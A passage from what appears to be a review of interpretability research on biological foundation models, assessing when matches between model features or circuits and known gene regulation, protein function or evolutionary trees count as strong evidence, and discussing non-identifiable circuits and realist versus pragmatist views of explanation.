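Kendiukhov also found that edge strength explains only 1% of the variation in how strongly the corresponding genes correlate in the same cells. This counts against the simplest co-expression account, in which each edge just copies a correlation between two genes. Geneformer may still have learned how larger groups of genes vary together. The edges connect related biology much more often than expected by chance, but they are almost useless for predicting whether a gene's expression will rise or fall.

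### How much can an incomplete database excuse?

TRRUST lists only a fraction of true regulatory links, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Geneformer could respond correctly to a knockdown and still fail the test because nobody had recorded the relevant targets. The test would have to miss about four in every five successes for the true success rate to be 30% when the measured rate is 6%. Such a high miss rate is possible because some transcription factors have only one or two known targets in these data, and the responding features supply only about 50 top genes per knockdown.

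The circuits score better against a larger reference. Kendiukhov compared them with data on 184 transcription factors in five cell lines from ChIP-seq, a laboratory method that finds where a transcription factor binds to DNA. The circuits' predicted pairs were 2.06 times as likely as an average pair to have binding evidence. The equivalent figure for TRRUST was 1.12.

But 37.5% of all possible pairs count as bound in the ChIP-seq data, and the comparison included some 22,000 genes, many of them presumably silent in K562 cells. Geneformer receives only active genes, and transcription factors bind mostly near active genes, so the circuits could score well without any information about which factor controls which gene. Repeating the comparison with only the genes active in K562 cells would test this. A factor can also bind near a gene without changing its expression.

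A separate study is more favorable to the models. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models*, measured how close two genes' vectors are inside scGPT and Geneformer, and used this to predict whether TRRUST links the genes. In scGPT, adding the vectors to simple expression measures raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.627 in kidney cells and from 0.649 to 0.691 in immune cells. The gains were smaller in two sets of lung cells. Earlier tests had found that attention weights added no value, although those tests mostly concerned knockdown responses.

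The gain persisted when either the transcription factors or the targets in the test pairs were absent from the training pairs, but it shrank to at most 0.003 when both were absent. The method therefore seems to depend on at least one of the two genes appearing in the training pairs, as it would if it had learned what kinds of genes TRRUST tends to list. It also identified which gene in a pair was the regulator, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. But TRRUST's links always start from a transcription factor, so recognising transcription factors would usually be enough to identify the regulator.

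### Indirect effects and training on knockdowns

CRISPRi also has limits as a reference. If A activates B and B activates C, turning down A lowers both B and C, and the measured changes don't show that only B is a direct target of A. Cells may also compensate before they are measured. According to the preprint, CRISPRi shows the state a cell settles into, not its immediate response.

This is a fair defence against the test of 48 transcription factors, which looked for direct targets. It is a weaker defence against the directional test, because the circuits' predictions don't require the effect to be direct. If a gene's expression fell as a result of three intermediate steps, a prediction of "down" would still count as correct. Only compensation strong enough to cancel or reverse the change would make a correct circuit look wrong.

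Another reply is that Geneformer could not have learned causes because it trained on undisturbed cells. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) describes a model trained instead on CRISPRi experiments, with 60,505 K562 cells and interventions at 447 places in the genome. The model's attention maps recovered known regulatory structure without labels. The researchers then used the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its predictions are to each input, to map the effects of blocking TfR1, a protein that brings iron into cells. They had kept TFRC, the gene for TfR1, out of training as a target.

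According to *Central Dogma Transformer II*, this map agreed with clinical and preclinical findings on a drug against TfR1 in five of ten functional categories. The paper treats the other five as untested predictions. Keeping TFRC out of training makes this a better test than matching a pathway database, but five out of ten means little without a comparison to maps for other genes. Those maps might also agree with the drug's effects in four or five categories, since blocking almost any essential gene disturbs growth and stress responses.

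### A simulated cell with known wiring

Researchers can avoid both incomplete databases and unknown indirect effects by using synthetic cell data, as Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) did in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from one output of a network and works backwards, dividing the output among the inputs that contributed to it. Each input gets a positive or negative relevance score.

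They first applied it to classifiers of blood and brain cells built on scGPT and on Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that read a cell as a list of gene names. Genes with high relevance were often markers, the genes biologists use to recognise a cell type. Relevance predicted which genes were markers much better than expression level did. For blood subtypes, it predicted them better in cells the classifier labelled correctly than in cells it got wrong.

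Part of this agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had checked candidate markers against expression in the same dataset. An accurate classifier would probably use a gene that separates the cell types there. Another result is harder to predict from the labels. For four pairs of similar T cells, each sharing two markers, the shared markers had almost no relevance on their own. They mattered through their interactions with the other genes in the cell, which a list of markers doesn't show.

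A marker identifies a cell type and need not cause anything, so the researchers turned to regulation. They simulated cells with 128 genes, each controlled by ten others chosen at random. The expression levels x changed according to

```
dx = (A·x + b + γ) dt + noise
```

where A holds the strength of every link, b sets the baseline and γ is the intervention on one gene. The direct effects are A·γ. Once the system settles, the total effects are −A⁻¹·γ, which include every indirect route. In a toy chain where gene 1 raises gene 2 with strength 2, gene 2 raises gene 3 with strength 1, and each gene decays at rate 1, raising gene 1 by one unit directly affects only gene 2. After the system settles, genes 2 and 3 have both risen by two units.

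Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million undisturbed simulated cells. They then added STATE, a network that predicts responses to interventions, and trained the pair on about a million altered cells covering all 128 genes. The combined model's predicted profile was usually closest to that of the right intervention. But its average error across all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 obtained by always predicting the mean altered cell.

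The researchers computed two kinds of relevance for each predicted gene. One measured the contribution of the input that identifies the altered gene. The other measured the contribution of that gene's expression in an undisturbed cell, which is closer to what people hope to learn from Geneformer. They compared both with the true network and with 999 rewired versions, in which each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links but the links joined different genes.

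Relevance from a gene's own expression identified direct targets slightly better than expected from the rewired networks (p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 rewired networks). It didn't recover the total effects or whether a target's expression would rise or fall. Relevance from the intervention input did better, but only about as well as the model's own predictions, which don't require examining the network's internals. The actual changes in the simulated cells, used without any model, identified the true links much better than any of these methods.

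Even with interventions on every gene and all the true wiring known, the model's internal computations only partly reflected that wiring. This makes it less likely that training on knockdowns will be enough, although the study tested one model with moderate accuracy on an artificial system. Relevance was more useful for judging the model's accuracy. The more a prediction depended on the intervention input, the more accurate it tended to be, with a correlation of 0.897, or 0.666 after allowing for simple properties of the output.

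The researchers then imitated biologists' incomplete knowledge by revealing, for each intervention, only which of the six most strongly changed genes were direct targets. Both kinds of relevance beat randomly chosen targets and a control that swapped the interventions. With only those results, a paper could have reported that the model had learned gene regulation. But neither kind matched the true network significantly better than it matched the rewired ones. Relevance had identified genes that change a lot but had not distinguished direct targets from the rest.

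An incomplete reference can therefore hide a failure as well as a success. The rewired networks revealed this failure because they kept each gene's number of links. Researchers can rewire TRRUST in the same way, as Kendiukhov did when he tested Geneformer's attention weights.

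## When is a match with known biology strong evidence?

Comparing a match with rewired networks is one way to test it severely, so that it would probably fail if the claimed mechanism were absent. Five conditions make a test more severe:

- The researchers state the prediction before they see the result. Pavlidis and colleagues could explain their fruit fly genes so easily because they looked for reasons after the scan had picked the genes.
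- The prediction gives a number, a position or a direction, which can be wrong in more ways than a word like "mitosis".
- The test uses data that played no part in finding or naming the feature.
- A rival explanation, such as co-expression, predicts a different result.
- A laboratory experiment, and not a database or another model, decides whether the prediction succeeded.

### Turning labels into predictions

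Language models now write labels much faster than people can check them. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents built on GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder and categorized 2,984 of them as ligand-binding sites. Such a label is useful as evidence only if it implies something that could turn out to be false.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested labels in this way. They studied 141 features from a middle layer of Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The language model Claude wrote a one-sentence description of each feature based on stretches of protein that activated it. For the 17 features that passed a screening test, Jedryszek and Crook split the description into a claim about amino acids and a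 claim about context. "Zinc coordination", for example, implies that a feature responds to cysteine and histidine, which hold most of the zinc in proteins, and that it prefers the ones that actually bind zinc. They chose the matching database annotation for each context before calculating any scores.

All the claims about amino acids held, as expected, because Claude had seen which amino acids activated each feature. Sixteen of the 17 descriptions also named a context, and 11 of those context claims held. A context claim counted as holding if the 95% confidence interval for the enrichment was entirely above 1. If the contexts were unrelated to the features, we would expect fewer than one of the 16 to pass.

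The size of the enrichment depends on whether the baseline is all amino acids or only histidines. One feature responds to the histidine in the HRD motif, a three-amino-acid sequence in the active site of kinases. It was active at 17 positions, nine of them in the motif. The data contained 23 of these motifs among 196,175 amino acids, of which about 4,940 were histidines.

```
relative to all amino acids:  (9 / 17) / (23 / 196,175) ≈ 4,500
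relative to histidines:       (9 / 17) / (23 / 4,940)   ≈ 114
```

A feature that responded to every histidine, regardless of context, would score about 40 on the upper line but only 1 on the lower line. Jedryszek and Crook used the calculation on the lower line, so a response to the amino acid alone could not support a claim that a feature depends on context. Four zinc features scored between 6 and 13 by this method.

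The same calculation showed that another of Claude's descriptions was wrong. Claude described one feature as responding to proline at structural boundaries, which is plausible because proline often sits at the edge of a helix. But the feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines, and these were slightly less likely than the average proline to be at a boundary, so it just detects proline. Two of the other four failures are less clear because they depend on only a handful of positions.

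Claude had also seen some of the database's annotations when it wrote the descriptions. Jedryszek and Crook therefore repeated the tests without the proteins it had seen, and every verdict stayed the same. When they also removed proteins that had supplied examples Claude never saw, two features had too few positions left to test and a third feature no longer passed.

### What the filters discard

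The screening test was less informative than the labels. Claude had to find the intruder among five stretches of protein, the other four of which activated the same feature. It succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 36% for a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids. When the intruder had the same main amino acid as the others, Claude did no better than chance, so passing this test is weak evidence about context.

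Jedryszek and Crook also tried to save money by filtering out features before Claude saw them. The filter kept a feature only if autoencoders trained from two other random starting points had learned a similar direction. This cut the number of features Claude judged per success from 8.3 to 1.9, but it discarded all four zinc features and the HRD feature. Of the features that passed the screening test, the filter kept six of the seven that respond broadly to one amino acid, but only three of the ten that respond to an amino acid in particular contexts.

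Simon and Zou found amino-acid detectors in a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, so the filter favours the kind of feature that requires the least learning. A second autoencoder is still a useful check on an unlabelled hub in Geneformer, but a hub that does not reappear in it could be real.

Protein labels can also pass the simplest null model, an untrained autoencoder. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures, reports that 13.7% of a trained autoencoder's features received a biological label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained one. In the single-cell models that Zhang and colleagues studied, random directions did as well as trained features. The same kind of label can therefore be much stronger evidence in one model than in another.

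Jedryszek and Crook say that finding out whether Boltz-1 uses its features would require causal interventions.

### Comparing features with damaged proteins

The comparison with deep mutational scanning in *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* meets two of the conditions well. The measurements were not used in training, and the prediction was graded, with more silenced positions meaning a greater loss of function.

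But the same trend could have another explanation. Protein language models are good at recognising harmful mutations, so a harmful mutation may disturb many of ESM-2's features, whatever their labels. Researchers could test this by counting the positions at which a mutation silences unlabelled features that are normally just as active. If those counts predicted the damage equally well, the label "kinase domain" would not improve the prediction.

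The study also reports that, in five tests of kinase activity, the silenced positions were concentrated in subdomain IX of the enzyme, where damage is known to impair kinases. A specific location is a more demanding prediction than an overall trend, but only if the researchers name it in advance. Kinases have about a dozen conserved subdomains, and damage to several others, including the one that contains the HRD motif, also disables them, so many of the possible results would have had a good explanation.

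### Motif and domain detectors in ESM-2

Researchers can use ESM-2's activations to predict which amino acids touch in a folded protein. When much of the sequence is hidden, revealing a few more amino acids sometimes suddenly improves these predictions. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) examines this jump in two proteins. In the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing two more amino acids raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

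For each protein, the two inputs are almost identical, which makes it easier to find what causes the jump. The researchers ran ESM-2 on the input with more amino acids, replaced a feature's value at one position with its value from the other run, and measured how far the score fell. Of about 13 million combinations of feature and position, 2,401 were enough to keep 70% of the score for MetXA, and 1,801 were enough for TOP2.

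Nainani and colleagues then examined the important features by hand. Some features in an early layer respond to short patterns, or motifs, such as an isoleucine two positions further along the chain. Others in later layers respond to whole domains, the larger units that make up proteins. They proposed that the motif detectors activate the domain detectors, which improve the contact predictions.

They tested 23 of the domain labels, which they had written down beforehand, on a much larger set of proteins, comparing proteins that had the domain with others of similar length that did not. Either 17 or 18 of the labels reached an AUROC of 0.95 (the text and the abstract give different counts). This is good evidence for most of the labels, and the interventions are good evidence that ESM-2 uses the features in these two cases.

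The biological story about the circuit is less secure. In layer 8, detectors for MetXA's own type of domain accounted for about 10% of the part of the score that depended on the layer's features, while detectors for domains that MetXA doesn't have, such as transketolase and DHFR, accounted for 38%. Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 cross-checks related folds. But the transketolase and DHFR labels were among those that fell short of 0.95 in the larger test, so the labels may be too narrow, and these features may respond to something that MetXA shares with those families.

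The researchers also measured the links between features. In MetXA, the strongest 20% of links accounted for about three quarters of the total effect, and most of the late domain detectors had at least one of these links from a motif detector. Such links could easily occur by chance, so they are weak evidence for the proposed circuit. If a domain detector had ten possible links from motif detectors, and each had a 20% chance of being among the strongest, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Only 28 of the 316 strongest links joined two labelled features, so most of the circuit still has no biological interpretation.

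Nainani and colleagues are clear that these links are causal dependencies inside ESM-2 and do not address biochemical mechanisms.

### Who decides whether steering worked?

Steering a model towards a particular kind of output can be impressive, but its value as evidence about proteins depends on who or what judges the result.

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) steered ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from ESM-2's activations. They turned down a feature associated with hydrophobic (water-avoiding) amino acids while ESMFold was predicting the structure of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The predicted structure's water-exposed surface grew by 31.5%. The predicted structure also changed when ESMFold received myoglobin's normal sequence and only the activations differed.

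This shows that ESMFold's predictions depend on that direction in ESM-2. It reveals nothing new about myoglobin, because a protein with the normal sequence still folds normally. If anything, a laboratory test would show that steering made the prediction worse. Parsan and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods, such as a linear probe, might have produced the same effect.

In *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025) used ESM-2 to generate short proteins containing zinc fingers, small folds that a zinc ion holds together. They amplified two features that respond to known zinc fingers and generated 180 sequences. Annotation software found 24 matches to known zinc-finger motifs or families. Amplifying only one of the features gave three matches, while amplifying random features gave none.

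The random features are a useful control, but they don't rule out the possibility that the feature merely makes cysteine and histidine more common. Zinc fingers contain these amino acids at characteristic distances, and proteins with more of them would sometimes have the right spacing by chance. A better control would amplify features that simply detect cysteine or histidine. The software recognises motifs, so its matches don't show that any of the proteins would bind zinc.

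*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* tried to steer a model towards more active versions of amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. The researchers predicted activity with another protein language model, which they had trained on measured amylase activity. Of 45 interventions, 11 changed the predicted activity significantly, but only four increased it. The researchers leave laboratory tests to future work, so the four increases could reflect better enzymes or sequences whose activity the second model overestimates.

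None of the three steering studies made and tested the proteins. Among the cases so far, the closest to laboratory confirmation is the experimental support for MDM4, a gene P-NET had scored highly. But P-NET's developers had assigned a unit to that gene in advance, so they did not have to find an unknown feature and interpret it.

### Evolutionary distances in Evo 2

The interpretability company Goodfire found an unusually precise match in the DNA model Evo 2. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* compares the model's activations with the evolutionary distances between more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The researchers sampled random stretches covering about 5% of each genome and averaged Evo 2's activations over them. They fitted a projection from these averages to ten dimensions, so that the angles between species matched their distances on the evolutionary tree.

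The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in the fit and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that the researchers had left out. The second figure is the real test, and it is still high. A quantitative match that extends to new species is much stronger evidence than a matching label.

But DNA composition could also explain this result. Related bacteria tend to have similar composition, including the share of the letters G and C and the codons (three-letter codes for amino acids) they use most. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters predicted a species' place in the ten-dimensional space, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent what Goodfire calls the "style" of a genome without representing how species are related.

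Researchers could test how much of the geometry in Evo 2's activations comes from DNA composition by rewriting one species' genes with the codon preferences of a distant species. Most amino acids have several codons, so this could be done without changing any proteins. If the activations moved most of the way toward those of the distant species, composition would explain most of the geometry. A simpler check would be to fit the same ten-dimensional projection to the letter frequencies alone and see whether they predicted the left-out branches as well as Evo 2's activations did.

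*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent replication attempt, found the same pattern but a much weaker match. The correlation after fitting was 0.504, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. A harder test can't explain the gap, because both figures describe species used in the fit, although the replicators believed that Goodfire's came from left-out branches. Their choice of species might explain it, since they took whatever was in three blocks of a public dataset. They had only four and a half days and one GPU, so their result is not strong evidence against Goodfire's, but it does suggest that the exact correlation depends on the data.

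A high correlation can also hide mistakes in the tree. If most pairs of species are distantly related, a model could score well by separating the major groups, even if it got the order of branching within them wrong. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* tests whether models recover evolutionary trees, and reports that existing protein language models consistently fail. Evo 2 reads DNA and might do better, but it would need to pass a test like this to justify the claim that it contains the tree of life.

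### An algorithm for blood development

In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for a similar geometry in a single-cell model and tried to turn it into a working tool. Blood cells develop from stem cells through a series of branching steps. Kendiukhov wanted to know whether distances inside scGPT follow these steps.

An automated search with AI agents tried dozens of possible structures, including some for other biological processes. Each had to pass the same thresholds, which Kendiukhov had fixed in advance. The blood hypothesis was the first to pass them all, while a paired hypothesis about a different biological target failed. On new data, the method met the thresholds for two outside collections of cells but not for a small set from the lung.

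The resulting algorithm takes the expression of 1,200 genes in a cell, multiplies it by fixed numbers from scGPT's attention heads, and uses a small trained adaptor to reduce the result to ten numbers. The adaptor learns from the known number of developmental steps between cell types. Part of the match with biology therefore comes from the training, as with ProtSAE, so only the tests on other cells count as evidence.

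On those tests, the algorithm ordered cells from stem cell to mature cell more accurately than the competing methods. Its correlation with the known order, ignoring direction, was 0.439, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the next best. The algorithm was also the best at separating some similar types of immune cell, though other methods did better on several broader classifications.

How much of this success comes from scGPT is less clear. Both main steps are linear, so they collapse into one:

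```
z = (xA − b)W = x(AW) − bW
```

Here x is the cell's expression, A holds the fixed numbers from scGPT, and W and b belong to the adaptor. AW is a single table of weights on the original genes. Training directly on gene expression could in principle produce the same table, so scGPT can't supply information that the expression data lack and can only make a good table easier to find.

The adaptor's training matters. Kendiukhov tried three versions of the adaptor on the same numbers from scGPT. The best got the winning score of 0.439, but another scored 0.235, below all the competing methods. To measure scGPT's contribution, one could train the best adaptor directly on gene expression, then train it again with random numbers in place of A. If either version did as well, the algorithm would still be useful, but its score would be poor evidence that scGPT had learned how blood develops.

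Kendiukhov also removed parts of the extracted algorithm to see which ones mattered. This shows how the algorithm works, but testing whether scGPT itself uses the same geometry to predict hidden genes would require intervening on scGPT.

### Six levels of result

Kendiukhov sorts possible results in this field into six levels, shown here with examples:

| Level | What researchers have shown | Example |
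|---|---|---|
| 1 | They can decode a biological property from the model | Evolutionary distance in Evo 2 |
| 2 | A feature has a coherent biological interpretation | F1573, the mitosis feature |
| 3 | The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders | Boltz-1's zinc features, compared with amino-acid identity |
| 4 | Intervening on the feature changes the model's computation | Motif and domain detectors in ESM-2 |
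| 5 | The result transfers to other data, models or species, or becomes a standalone tool | The blood-development algorithm |
| 6 | It predicts an unknown biological fact, which a later experiment confirms | None of the studies in this section |

He says that most of the difficult work begins between levels 3 and 5. The levels are a good guide to ambition, but a result can reach a high level without passing the lower ones. For example, the blood algorithm works as a standalone tool, but its advantage over a direct fit to gene expression is uncertain, and nobody has shown that scGPT uses the same geometry. It is therefore better to list the tests a result has passed than to give only its highest level.

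### Testing a "zinc-binding" feature

Suppose an autoencoder trained on a protein language model produces a feature, Z, and the 20 proteins that activate it most all bind zinc. The following tests would show how far to trust the label "zinc-binding". All the numbers are invented.

1. **Write down the prediction.** Z should respond to cysteines and histidines that bind zinc much more often than to other cysteines and histidines. The researchers fix the activity threshold, the statistical test and the set of proteins before they look at the results. If they can't say which result would count against the label, it isn't ready to test.

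2. **Use new protein families.** The researchers leave out every family that helped to train the autoencoder or name the feature. In the remaining proteins, 5% of cysteines and histidines bind zinc. Z is active on 200 of them, and 120 of these (60%) bind zinc, which is a twelvefold enrichment. About 10 out of 200 would refute the label, since that is the rate for cysteines and histidines in general.

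3. **Test the closest rivals.** Cysteines also bind iron and form disulfide bonds, and some iron-binding proteins hold the metal with pairs of cysteines spaced much like those in zinc fingers. The researchers compare zinc sites with iron sites that have similar spacing. If Z responds to both equally often, "zinc-binding" is wrong and "metal-binding cysteines" may be right. They also compare Z with a simple search for known zinc motifs. If the search finds the same sites, Z may be a motif detector.

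4. **Repeat the analysis on a null model.** The researchers shuffle the language model's weights, train a new autoencoder and search it just as thoroughly for zinc features. If it contains one as good as Z, the match doesn't depend on what the language model learned.

5. **Remove the feature.** The researchers hide one zinc-binding cysteine and ask the model to predict it from the rest of the protein. Normally the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80. With Z removed from the other positions, this falls to 0.45, but removing other features that are just as active there lowers it only to 0.76. Predictions of cysteines in disulfide bonds hardly change. If removing Z had no more effect than removing the control features, this test would provide no evidence that the model uses Z. Boltz-1 has at least four zinc features in one layer, so the researchers would also remove similar features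 together before concluding that the model doesn't use them.

6. **Measure zinc in the laboratory.** The researchers choose 20 proteins that activate Z but have no recorded link to zinc, and 20 others with similar arrangements of cysteine and histidine that don't activate it. A laboratory that doesn't know which group each protein belongs to produces all 40 and measures their zinc content. It finds zinc in 14 proteins from the first group and four from the second, a difference that would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. If the counts had been eight and seven, Z would have failed to predict anything new about zinc.

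7. **Change the predicted site.** In the 14 proteins that bind zinc, the laboratory replaces the cysteines that activate Z, one at a time, and in separate copies replaces cysteines that don't. If Z marks the binding site, only the first kind of change should greatly reduce zinc binding. If both kinds have the same effect, Z may recognise proteins that bind zinc without locating the place where they do it. The laboratory also has to check that the altered proteins still fold, because a misfolded protein could lose its zinc wherever the change was.

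Z would still be a useful detector of zinc sites if it failed step 5 but passed steps 6 and 7, even though the language model didn't use it. If Z passed step 5 but failed step 6, the model would be relying on a feature that works for known zinc proteins but doesn't help find new ones.

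## If several mechanisms fit the same model, does it matter which is true?

Suppose the zinc feature Z passes its ablation test. A different set of features in the same protein model might pass an equally good test and suggest a different account of how the model finds zinc sites. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when several values of it fit the available evidence equally well. Circuits can be non-identifiable in the same sense, because more than one may pass even a causal test.

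### Two circuits for XOR

The logic function XOR ("exclusive or") is on when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is on. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is on but not both. Another is to check whether only A is on or only B is on. This invented network does both and adds the results:

```
circuit 1:  p = 1 if A + B ≥ 0.5    at least one input is on
            q = 1 if A + B ≥ 1.5    both are on
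circuit 2:  r = 1 if A − B ≥ 0.5    only A is on
            s = 1 if B − A ≥ 0.5    only B is on
output:     on if (p − q) + (r + s) ≥ 1
```

| A | B | p − q | r + s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | off |

If researchers delete r and s, the output is still right for all four inputs, so circuit 1 is enough to explain the behaviour. But the output is also right if they delete p and q instead, so circuit 2 is enough too. Researchers who stopped at the first working circuit would report whichever they happened to find.

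A stricter test shows that neither circuit is the complete mechanism. If circuit 1 were the only mechanism, setting p to 0 when only A is on would turn the output off, but r keeps it on. Researchers can try every such intervention on a network with four units, but not on one as large as Geneformer.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Some of the team behind the dead-salmon paper had earlier run this kind of search on real networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained XOR networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They judged explanations by the criteria researchers apply to larger models.

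Many researchers look for a part of a network that reproduces the whole network's output, then interpret that part. In the example, 85 circuits gave the same output as the full network on every test input. Méloux and colleagues then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit, and accepted an assignment if it agreed with the neurons' activity at every step. They found 45,543 acceptable interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

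Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for places in the network where it could be running. They test a candidate place by swapping activity between two runs:

1. Run the network on one input and record the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate value, such as "A or B".
2. Run it on another input, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activity.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

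The score is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs. Méloux and colleagues tried the two ways of computing XOR described above and found 159 placements with a perfect score, some for each algorithm. Although this test is causal, it couldn't show which algorithm the network was running or where.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them differ only in what the last neuron would do if both neurons feeding it were off, which no input causes. Others conflict. One neuron becomes less active as more inputs turn on, so it signals "not both" with a cut-off at −0.003 and "neither" with a cut-off at 0.321. Another neuron in the same layer behaves similarly. In twelve of the interpretations, one of these neurons signals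 "not both" and the other signals "neither", and in the remaining twelve the roles are swapped.

When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

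Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for Geneformer, which has to predict thousands of genes. But Geneformer is much larger than that network, and nobody has counted its circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced the output, so more realistic data doesn't remove the problem. But the layers they searched were only three neurons wide, so the result doesn't show what happens in wider layers.

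### Choosing the biological explanation

Suppose 500 interpretations of a circuit fit equally well, and each has a 1% chance of resembling some textbook pathway. If the interpretations were independent, the chance that at least one would resemble a pathway is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Real interpretations overlap, so the actual chance is lower. Still, a researcher who prefers familiar biology will often find a match, mostly because there are so many candidates.

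The resemblance would be stronger evidence if researchers also reported how many equally good circuits lacked it. If 450 of the 500 interpretations contained the same pathway, the choice between them would hardly matter to a biologist, but if only five did, the pathway's presence would reflect the researcher's choice of interpretation.

Published circuits in Geneformer rarely come with a count of the other mechanisms that fit the model equally well. But Kendiukhov found so much redundancy among Geneformer's features that other sets of them might support much the same predictions.

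### Why realists want the true mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains one real explanation of its behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful only to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer, not just its output. By this standard, circuit 1 is an incomplete explanation of the invented network because it leaves out r and s.

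They support their claim that there is only one such explanation by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If a theory keeps making accurate new predictions, it is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. Similarly, they argue, an explanation that predicts a network's activations layer by layer probably describes what the network does.

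The XOR results weaken this argument. When 159 placements pass the same test and many of them conflict, most must be wrong, so it is unsurprising when a wrong one passes. The argument works better for an explanation that correctly predicts something its rivals get wrong.

Realists have a stronger reason for wanting the true mechanism, since only the true one supports claims about new conditions. Suppose the invented network receives a new kind of input, with A and B both at 0.6. Their sum is 1.2, so circuit 1 detects "at least one but not both" and turns on. Their difference is 0, so circuit 2 stays off. The full network turns on. A researcher who had explained the network by circuit 2 alone would have been right about all four original inputs but wrong about this one.

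Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that nobody can list a network's behaviour on every possible input. A description of behaviour alone must leave some inputs out or lump different ones together, so it is a poor guide to inputs unlike those tested.

Biologists usually care about what happens under new conditions in the cell, not just in the model. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a classic example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, one can accurately calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the flagpole explains the shadow. The difference matters when somebody changes one of them, because a taller pole casts a longer shadow but stretching the shadow doesn't raise the pole. Likewise, the predictions of the rival causal accounts of the invented genes A and B differ only when somebody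 silences A.

Posner and colleagues also warn that interpretability research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". They cite experiments on models that predicted planetary orbits accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Even the one true circuit in such a model would not be Newton's law. They propose training models to organise what they learn around reusable mechanisms from the start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, expect good predictors to contain explanatory knowledge already. The single-cell results favour Posner and colleagues, since a perfectly faithful account of Geneformer might only describe co-expression.

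### When prediction and control are enough

If a laboratory wants to find zinc sites in proteins similar to those it has tested, it has little reason to care which circuit finds them. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control something. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the AI safety problems it ultimately wants to solve.

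Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which stating the goal of the explanation helped. Critics of a method for locating variables inside networks objected that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation would misrepresent how the network works. The method's defenders replied, in part, that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network. Both sides can be right, because people can manipulate a network through a pathway that is normally dormant.

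One reader replied to Google DeepMind's post that researchers can rarely foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be used, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. If that's right, judging explanations by their expected use would undervalue some of the best ones.

A more immediate problem is that usefulness is itself a proxy, so researchers can over-optimise it (the Goodhart problem again). *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that worked on the data used to develop them but failed on different data.

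In the amylase study, for example, a second protein model predicted how active each altered enzyme would be. If researchers tried thousands of interventions and kept those with the best predicted activity, they would increasingly select enzymes whose activity the second model had overestimated. A pragmatist can reply that researchers should use a better test of usefulness, such as making the enzymes and measuring how fast they break down starch. That is a good reply, but the test has to come after the selection and costs much more than running a model.

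### Using a story to choose an experiment

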